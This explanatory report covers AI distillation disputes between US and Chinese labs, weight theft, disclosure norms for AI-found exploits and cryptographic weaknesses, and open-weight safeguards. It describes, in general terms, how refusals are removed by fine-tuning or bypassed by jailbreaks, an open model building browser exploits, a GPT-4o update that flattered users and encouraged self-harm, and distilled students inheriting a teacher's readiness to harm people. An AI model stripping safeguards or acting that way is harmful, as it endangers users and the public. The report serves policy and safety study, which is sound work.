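The US government went further on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing those three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of "industrial-scale" distillation since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They alleged that Moonshot AI had drawn on 18 American models for Kimi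 K2 and Kimi K3. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that Z.ai allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, and that the agencies dispute DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million because it leaves out distilled data. On the Chinese state's role, the agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

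China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) translates the reply, in which the ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accuses the United States of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatens countermeasures. The ministry had responded similarly to an earlier accusation about Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the ministry flatly denied the distillation while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

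The ministry is right that borrowing goes both ways. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But the Chinese companies chose to publish those models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Breaking those restrictions isn't necessarily illegal. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (*AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026) that American companies chose to lobby instead of suing because neither country's law gives them a clear basis for a case.

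People who know the industry disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The China specialist Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and pointed to the original research that Chinese laboratories publish.

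Interconnects used Anthropic's numbers to estimate the benefit. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the developers of Olmo 3, an American open model, used a set of 20 billion tokens for one stage of post-training. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much. Interconnects concludes that the practice helps but isn't crucial. Its estimate covers only what Anthropic detected, and the September advisory alleges much more.

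The official's claim is hard to test because the size of a campaign doesn't show how much the student model gained. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers. The evidence on reinforcement learning and the several-fold saving suggests that distillation speeds Chinese developers up considerably, but it doesn't support the claim that distillation is the main reason they have caught up.

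Stopping distillation would be difficult. The US agencies recommended improving detection, sharing more information between companies, and giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said companies' efforts against misuse in general had had "mixed success", since the companies also want their products to be easy to use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more hopeful. He argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

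### Does safety carry over?

Distillation can't copy a teacher model's filters and monitoring, because they are outside the model. The student may learn the teacher's refusals if the training data includes them, but a developer who wants better mathematics or programming has no reason to collect them. The extra training can also weaken the refusals the student already had.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured that weakening in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small models that already refused most harmful requests and distilled a larger model of the same family into each, using harmless instructions. They tried both plain text and the chat format people normally use with such models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where each model deteriorated most.

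| Student | Test | Before | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the rate stayed below 6% for all three. The increase on SORRY-Bench may not be specific to distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data in chat format raised Gemma's rate there to 53.2%, slightly more than distillation did.

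*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a case closer to the commercial one, in which the distiller sees only the teacher's answers. The student, Llama 3 8B, learned from Meditron-7B, a medical model. Given 50 harmful medical prompts, the student produced unsafe answers to 43, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for Llama 3 8B before the training. Because the teacher itself answered most of the prompts unsafely, the student could learn little caution from it.

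Safety results for the distilled versions of R1 are mixed. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that distillation reduced the original model's safety on every test. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that, in Chinese, the distilled models were about 2% less accurate at recognising risky content but gave somewhat fewer harmful replies. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a distilled model leaked information in 50% of cases on one privacy test, compared with 97% for an ordinary instruction-trained model, but it produced stereotypes about twice as often.

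Deliberately distilling safety into a student model can work. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the students learned safe behaviour from a teacher that refused nearly everything, without copying its habit of refusing harmless requests. But distillation can also make students less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports this result from an attempt to make students more resistant to attacks in several languages, even though attacks on the teacher, o1-mini, had succeeded only 3.1% of the time.

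Less visible tendencies can pass to the student even when the data has nothing to do with safety. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of a model to accept risks to people in pursuit of its goal, and another to avoid them. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and students were trained only on the correct answers. Tang and Yen tested the students with scenarios in which an AI agent must choose between its task and someone's welfare. Among the Qwen2.5-7B students, the one with the cautious teacher avoided harm in 59% of cases and the one with the reckless teacher in 31%. For Granite-4.1-8B students, the figures were 52% and 28%.

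Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. These were mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "rather", so a person checking the data would probably notice nothing. Leaving those tokens out of training shrank the difference between students by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. The effect was weaker with teachers from another model family, and the teachers did not consistently influence whether students refused harmful requests.

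A developer that distils a well-behaved model therefore can't count on the student to refuse what the teacher refuses, and has to do its own safety training. In *DART* (2026), the student also learned the teacher's reasoning without its restraint. The paper suggests this may be because the teacher's answers contain the knowledge a task requires but not the constraints the teacher followed when writing them.

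### Leak and theft

A leak or theft gives the recipient the model itself, with all of its abilities at once, without paying for training. The recipient can then run and change it like an open-weight model. An insider or an approved recipient may pass the weights on, as happened with LLaMA in 2023, or an intruder may copy them. A thief could even take an unreleased model, which a distiller can't access.

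The main barrier to stealing and using a model is the developer's security, followed by the cost of the chips to run it. The file size isn't an obstacle, since even a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on a single hard drive. A stolen copy falls behind the developer's newer models unless the thief can train it further or steal again.

Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as the most likely to try to steal model weights. They cite work by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, on the danger that stolen weights pose to society as well as to the developer's business. The danger is still largely hypothetical, as Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed case of such theft up to December 2025.

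Theft of know-how is better documented. In 2024, according to Axios, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about AI and passing them to two firms in China. Such secrets give a rival the details that leading developers have stopped publishing, but the rival still needs chips, data and months of training to produce a working model.

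## When publishing a finding helps attackers more than defenders

Leading developers keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, but some findings are also dangerous because of what they let people do. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) uses this term for the risk that true information, if it spreads, will do harm or help someone to do it. The hazard may come from precise data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or from a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone. Even drawing attention to public facts can be hazardous if it shows an attacker which of them matter.

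Information that helps an attacker may also help people protect themselves, so the definition doesn't settle whether to publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines which effect is likely to be larger. The paper considers only security against deliberate misuse, not other benefits of publication such as economic growth and scientific progress. A finding that helps attackers more than defenders may therefore still be worth publishing.

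### What tips the balance

Publication does little harm if attackers would have got the finding anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Researchers often also argue that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason to publish, and suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Attackers must also notice a paper and have the money and skills to apply it. Publication therefore matters most to people who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in the zone depends on what the researcher publishes. A new insight mostly helps expert groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write it themselves from the paper, and model weights help people who can't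 afford to train the model.

Defenders gain little from a warning about a danger they already know about. If the danger is new to them, the warning's value depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how quickly it can reach everyone at risk. A company can fix the code on its own website immediately, but if a type of lock is flawed, every owner has to replace theirs. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. For example, someone who knows how a detection system works can design an attack to avoid it.

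Shevlane and Dafoe's examples from different fields show how much the prospects for defence vary:

| Published finding | Is there a good defence? | How quickly can it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually a complete fix, often within weeks | Quickly, often through automatic updates |
| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up the master-key system | Slowly, one building at a time |
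| A centrifuge design for enriching uranium | No adequate defence against a nuclear bomb | There is nothing to spread |
| A way to imitate a person's voice | Partial, such as software that detects imitations | Slowly, because people must change their habits |

When a computer security researcher published the master-key attack in 2003, locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. He had followed the norms of his own field, but fixes take much longer to spread in locksmithing.

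### Why the norms of software security may not suit AI

AI researchers have borrowed from computer security too. OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the security term for warning a software maker before telling the public. Its critics also drew on security practice. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders need to understand the attack. One of two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 objected that OpenAI had waited several months, when software flaws are often made public after about one.

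Shevlane and Dafoe reply that AI misuse often exploits human habits, which are harder to fix than code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can remove. Warning the public can also do harm if people stop believing true information.

Detection helps only partly. Grover's developers found that the articles left after filtering out those their detector caught were harder to detect, unless they also trained the detector on many of them. A detector for faked voices might require surveillance of telephone calls, and would sometimes flag real people. The defender may also be a large company such as Facebook, whose own researchers could have made the discovery without the publication.

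Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They support this with reasoning and examples rather than measurements, and their main examples involve AI that imitates people. Models can now also attack software, where fixes are easiest to make and distribute, so by the same reasoning publication should be better for security there.

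### The Firefox study

Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so the code that fixes a security flaw appears online before the next version reaches users. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, Mozilla presents these fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws.

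*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on whether an open-weight model could build an attack from security fixes that were public but had not yet shipped. The team gave Z.ai's GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. They told the model to look for unshipped fixes, and it then worked unaided for up to 48 hours. The task was to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

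GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The whole project cost more than $100,000, because the team also had to build a realistic offline environment and run preliminary tests. Similar work on Google's Chrome browser cost about $100,000 and produced no successful attack, although Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger model might change that.

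Attackers used to need either a lot of time and expertise or access to a restricted model to exploit the patch gap. GLM-5.3 supplied the expertise, so the published fixes became useful to people who could not have exploited them before. Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone now includes these less skilled attackers, though it may lose some of the most skilled ones. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw that was not public, and if models can find such flaws unaided, more attackers will not need the published fix.

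Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep a fix private only until it is ready to ship, to release it faster, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. But GLM-5.3 needed no more than two days to build each attack, so a fix that is public for a full week before release gives an attacker with the model at least five days to exploit the flaw. Keeping the source code private may not solve the problem either, because Anthropic has shown that its Mythos model can work backwards from fixes for Windows, whose source code is not public.

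Models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version, Firefox 150, after Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of them, but that no human team could have found so many so fast. Ament and colleagues show in their Firefox study that the patch gap has become more dangerous, but they make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall.

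### Published and withheld results in cryptography

Encryption protects data with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds used on the web, but nobody has built one yet. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

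In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures that had passed two rounds of expert review. Qtonic Quantum's newsletter *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* reports that Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and that they withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the public announcement. Publication was easy to justify because HAWK was only a candidate and no deployed system depended on it.

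Anthropic shared its next results, which concerned the approved standards, with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. In the meantime, rumours spread online that AI had broken encryption. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that researchers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such advances. The group has 21 members, most of them at universities.

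The main result was a new quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack currently needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. The attack matters because, if cryptographers scaled up these standards in a certain way, security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than they had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards.

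Shevlane and Dafoe's factors clearly favour publication here. Attackers gained nothing they could use at the time, while defenders learned which designs to treat with more caution. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, choose the highest security level their applications can support, and combine methods that rely on different mathematics. Other results in the same collection strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, a less efficient alternative.

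Two days later, news emerged of findings that the companies had not published. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption at once.

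On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so software patches cannot fix them, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and chose not to publish their methods. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years sooner than previously planned.

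A defence exists, but it is spreading slowly. Under an executive order from June 2026, US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Full publication could help attackers for years before everyone had the fix. That supports withholding the details if an attacker could use them, but outsiders cannot judge how usable the details are.

Moving to new encryption also cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later.

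### What secrecy costs and how long it lasts

A vague warning also has drawbacks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security expert Christopher Soghoian criticises NIST for telling organisations to hurry without naming the affected algorithms. He fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems offline. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, reports that the announcement caused a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

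The warning also alerted rival laboratories that there is something to find. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the hidden result might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The companies have not confirmed this, but even a wrong guess directs attention to particular targets.

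They may find it soon. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which suggests that another laboratory with a comparable model could make similar ones. AISI found a lag of four to seven months for hacking, but the lag could be somewhat longer here because these findings came from unreleased models. Skill at hacking may also be a poor predictor of skill at mathematics. If the delay were around a year, Anthropic and OpenAI would have time to protect their own systems, but a government agency working to the 2035 deadline would remain exposed for much longer.

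Withholding a finding denies attackers some help, but pausing the research that might produce it also prevents defenders from learning what they need to replace. Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

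Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagrees with Soghoian about who should decide how companies do this research and who sees the results. He argues that the government should, because of its strong interest in encryption. That is a reasonable argument for telling the government first, but it doesn't answer the objection that laboratories abroad will continue the research.

The first argument for publication is that it lets outsiders scrutinize the work. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, and Anthropic and OpenAI give this as a reason to keep testing. Outside experts can also correct a company's account of its own work. CIRG could explain why the lattice attack was important in theory and harmless to current systems, but nobody outside the small group with access can do the same for the withheld findings.

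Publication also supports safety research. The patch gap had been a general worry until Ament and colleagues measured a cost and time that browser makers can plan around. Shevlane and Dafoe add that open research lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on, which they need in order to hold the laboratories accountable. They also consider systems that can cause accidents even when used with good intentions. Publishing the defect in such a system can lead other researchers to fix it, though the developer may do better to fix it before release.

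Secrecy also raises a question of fairness to people outside the large American laboratories. Soghoian understands that cryptographers who know the secret findings must stay silent or risk losing access to further information. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it. Martin reports that Anthropic announced on 8 December that it would stop all customers from using Claude for code-breaking. This stops criminals from using Claude for attacks, but it also takes a tool away from academics who test encryption to improve it.

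### Who follows which norms

Computer security has the most settled practice, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software maker, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Mozilla usually also keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla explains that it made an exception for a small sample of the flaws found with AI, because other software makers urgently needed to act. Ament and colleagues followed the usual practice by reporting the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, two days before Epoch AI published its report.

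AI developers have borrowed parts of this practice, but each decides how far to follow it. Anthropic warned HAWK's designers and had outsiders review the lattice results, then withheld the more sensitive findings. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and delayed publishing the model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Ament and colleagues, who had described their work as a security exercise, later met no refusals from the model or its providers, so the delay evidently did not prevent this kind of use.

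CIRG advises on how to disclose a break in encryption and warn those affected. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and it can review only what a company chooses to show it. The NSA has proposed stricter arrangements for American companies, including security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. US officials rarely require clearances for theoretical science, and in the 1990s the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

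## What happens to safeguards once weights are public

Z.ai spent two weeks strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards, but the model did not refuse any requests when Epoch AI's researchers later used it to build attacks. Most of a closed service's safeguards work only while the developer runs the model, so a developer that publishes weights has few left to strengthen.

| Safeguard | In a closed service | After the weights are public |
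|---|---|---|
| Filters | The developer blocks dangerous requests and answers | Whoever runs a copy can leave the filters out |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of abuse | The developer can't see what happens on other people's machines |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer chooses its customers and can expel them | Anyone can download a copy and pass it on |
| Content labels | The developer can mark output as AI-generated | Whoever runs a copy can switch the marking off |
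| Patches | One change protects every user | Only users who install the new version benefit |
| Recall | The developer can withdraw the model | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Refusals come with the weights, but further training can remove them |
| Missing knowledge | The model can't explain what it never learned | The gap comes with the weights, and filling it takes more training |

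### Controls that stay with the developer

Being unable to recall a model matters most when a fault appears after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

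A developer can still stop offering downloads. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends this to slow a model's spread, and also recommends publishing a safer replacement to make the old model obsolete sooner.

Developers of closed models also use monitoring to improve their other safeguards. If a new trick gets past a filter, the developer can notice it, block it and ban the account, so the filter doesn't have to be perfect at launch. The developer of an open-weight model loses these options on release, so it has to anticipate such tricks beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute describes the loss as permanent.

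Content labels can also be lost once weights are public, though this is less familiar. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, explains that a company offering an image generator can put a hidden mark in every picture. Websites and fact-checkers can then recognise the pictures as artificial. Someone who runs the generator privately can omit the mark, or retrain the model to remove it if the marking is part of the weights.

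Many people use large open-weight models through hosting companies, which can filter requests, check identities and ban customers, much as a closed developer does. Tse and colleagues consider hosting companies and download sites the main remaining points of control. But a user who dislikes one host's rules can look for another, or rent chips and run a private copy.

Developers can also publish a filter alongside the weights. Anyone can easily disable it, but the UK AI Security Institute still considers such add-ons useful against accidents and unskilled misuse. A school that builds a homework tutor on an open-weight model, for example, has good reason to leave the filter on.

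### How refusals come undone

Models' refusals vary in how well they work even before anyone tampers with them, and an attacker doesn't need to remove them if the model already complies. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's refusals) better than other Chinese open-weight models. But it blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models, and it would help users develop exploits. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either, according to TechInformed.

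CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. They can tamper with the weights, most simply by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training. A few examples are enough because the model already contains the knowledge, and the extra training only has to stop it from refusing. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

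*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the price of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. An attacker may not need to pay that. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the tests, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but they are consistent with what Epoch AI's researchers experienced.

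Tampering with a very large model takes expertise and expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues think that well-resourced groups pose most of the direct risk at the frontier. They distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary users who change nothing, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources similar to the original developer's. However, once one professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download it.

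Removing refusals also matters more as models improve. Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) studied the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. Tse and colleagues cite the study's finding that the gap widens with model size. Larger models may have more dangerous knowledge to reveal once their refusals are removed.

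### Weakening a model by accident

People can damage safety training without meaning to. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Budathoki and colleagues saw this effect after ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma 2 2B on harmless instructions.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data may weaken its refusals. One plausible explanation is that such data consists almost entirely of requests the model should fulfil, so training reinforces compliance but not refusal. For example, a bank might weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on polite, helpful answers to customers, even if none of the examples were harmful.

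The developer's safety test results no longer apply to the bank's version, and the bank may not know that it should test again. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change to training data, tools or training methods. The advice applies equally to deployers that fine-tune. Some of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite show that customers of closed services can weaken a model in the same way if the service offers fine-tuning. But the developer of a closed service still has its filters and can examine the altered model.

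### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can avoid relying on refusals by finding and removing documents on a dangerous subject from the training data before training begins, so that the model never learns the subject. According to Casper and colleagues, developers act this early because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and it is hard to remove afterwards.

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers filtered out text related to biological threats and trained language models on the rest. Their multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. Such filters generally save computing power by running a quick check on every document and a more careful one only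 on those that look suspicious.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. According to the UK AI Security Institute, filtering was over ten times as effective at resisting this retraining as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. This is probably because an attacker who wants to undo filtering has to collect the missing material and teach it to the model, whereas undoing a refusal only requires changing how the model behaves.

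The UK AI Security Institute considers filtering one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The other is an audit in which auditors with full access to the weights fine-tune the model themselves to find out how much harm it could do. The institute helped to produce *Deep Ignorance*, and *Open Technical Problems* also lists O'Brien and Casper as its first two authors, so much of the praise for filtering comes from people who worked on it. Some separate support comes from Anthropic's researchers, who also found that filtering pre-training data reduced harmful capabilities and preserved useful ones.

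The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example by pasting a document into the conversation or connecting the model to a search tool. Filtering therefore protects most against people who depend on the model for the knowledge itself, and less against someone who already has the right papers and wants them explained.

Filtering also has drawbacks. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, which could matter to a developer that wants its model to help biologists. A developer may discover a mistake in the filter only after a long training run, and might then have to retrain the model from scratch. Casper and colleagues doubt that a filter that works for one model will always work for the next. Larger models can learn more from fewer examples, so they might learn more from the small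 amount of text a filter misses. Models can also sometimes infer a dangerous fact by combining harmless pieces of information from different documents, and a filter that checks documents one at a time would not catch this.

### The filtering of gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Results from commercial developers are less encouraging. OpenAI's Wallace and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm to estimate the worst case and found that the filtering applied to that model was ineffective. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the successes in biology and suspect that the details of a filter matter a lot. They can't tell which details, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

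*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot AI's published account of the model. As the company scaled up post-training, the model steadily became better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot AI traced this to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

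To measure the effect, Moonshot AI compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to find a way to run its own code on the target. Given three attempts at each task, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%.

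The share of unsolved tasks therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker would still succeed at four out of five. Constantin reports that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 33% on the same test. Filtering reduced the increase over that score from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot AI said it aims not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI later found that it performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, which is consistent with that claim. But a model can meet Moonshot's standard and still be very good at hacking, and the standard loosens every time a closed developer releases a better model.

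The comparison also doesn't show how long the reduction lasts, because Moonshot AI reported no attempt to reverse it. Someone could fine-tune the released model on security material again. The unfiltered version gives a rough idea of what they might regain.

### Why hacking may be harder to filter than biology

Part of the reason is probably that dangerous biology is easier than hacking to separate from other knowledge. Much of it is in specialist documents that most users never need. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works for entire fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. An exploit is a program, and repairing a flaw takes much the same understanding as attacking it. A developer that removed everything useful to a hacker would also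 remove much of what makes the model good at code.

Hacking tasks also tend to come with the information they require. Moonshot AI's test gave the model the source code and a hint, and a real attacker can often supply the code too. Filtering can't stop a model from using text that someone gives it, and this known weakness applies to almost every such task.

Practice may contribute as well. A computer can check immediately whether a program works or an exploit succeeds, so reinforcement learning can improve these skills through millions of attempts. Even harmless programming tasks teach a model to read unfamiliar code and find errors. Biological experiments are slower and more expensive to check, so a model's ability in biology depends more on what it has read.

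However, the biology studies mainly tested the models' knowledge, whereas Moonshot AI tested whether its model could complete a task. A model might fail a test on viruses and still be useful to someone who gives it the right papers.

The two filters were also applied at different times. Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the new filter couldn't remove whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. For a fair comparison, a developer would have to remove security material from pre-training onward and then try to retrain the model. Moonshot AI's result is good evidence that late filtering does little against hacking, but only weak evidence about early filtering.

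### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers try to protect a model after it has learned a dangerous subject. Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing safeguards take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. Unlearning aims to make the model forget the subject. Either method, if it worked, would let developers treat a finished model instead of filtering trillions of words before training.

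These methods have mostly failed independent tests. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in August 2025 that anyone could undo current tamper-resistant techniques in minutes with just dozens of training examples. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which Łucki and colleagues broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples. The examples were unrelated to the forgotten subject, so they cannot have retaught it to the model. Unlearning must have hidden the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

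Developers of these defences often reported better results than later testers did. Developers naturally test a defence against the attacks they have in mind, but attackers can try others. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined how researchers evaluate such defences. Tse and colleagues conclude from it that common evaluation methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are. They suggest using wider margins of uncertainty when estimating the remaining risk for open-weight models than for closed ones.

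Even perfect unlearning would have the same weakness as filtering, because users could give the model the forgotten information in a prompt. Bengio and colleagues call tamper resistance promising but hard to achieve robustly. As of late 2026, Tse and colleagues still list durable safeguards as an unsolved technical problem.

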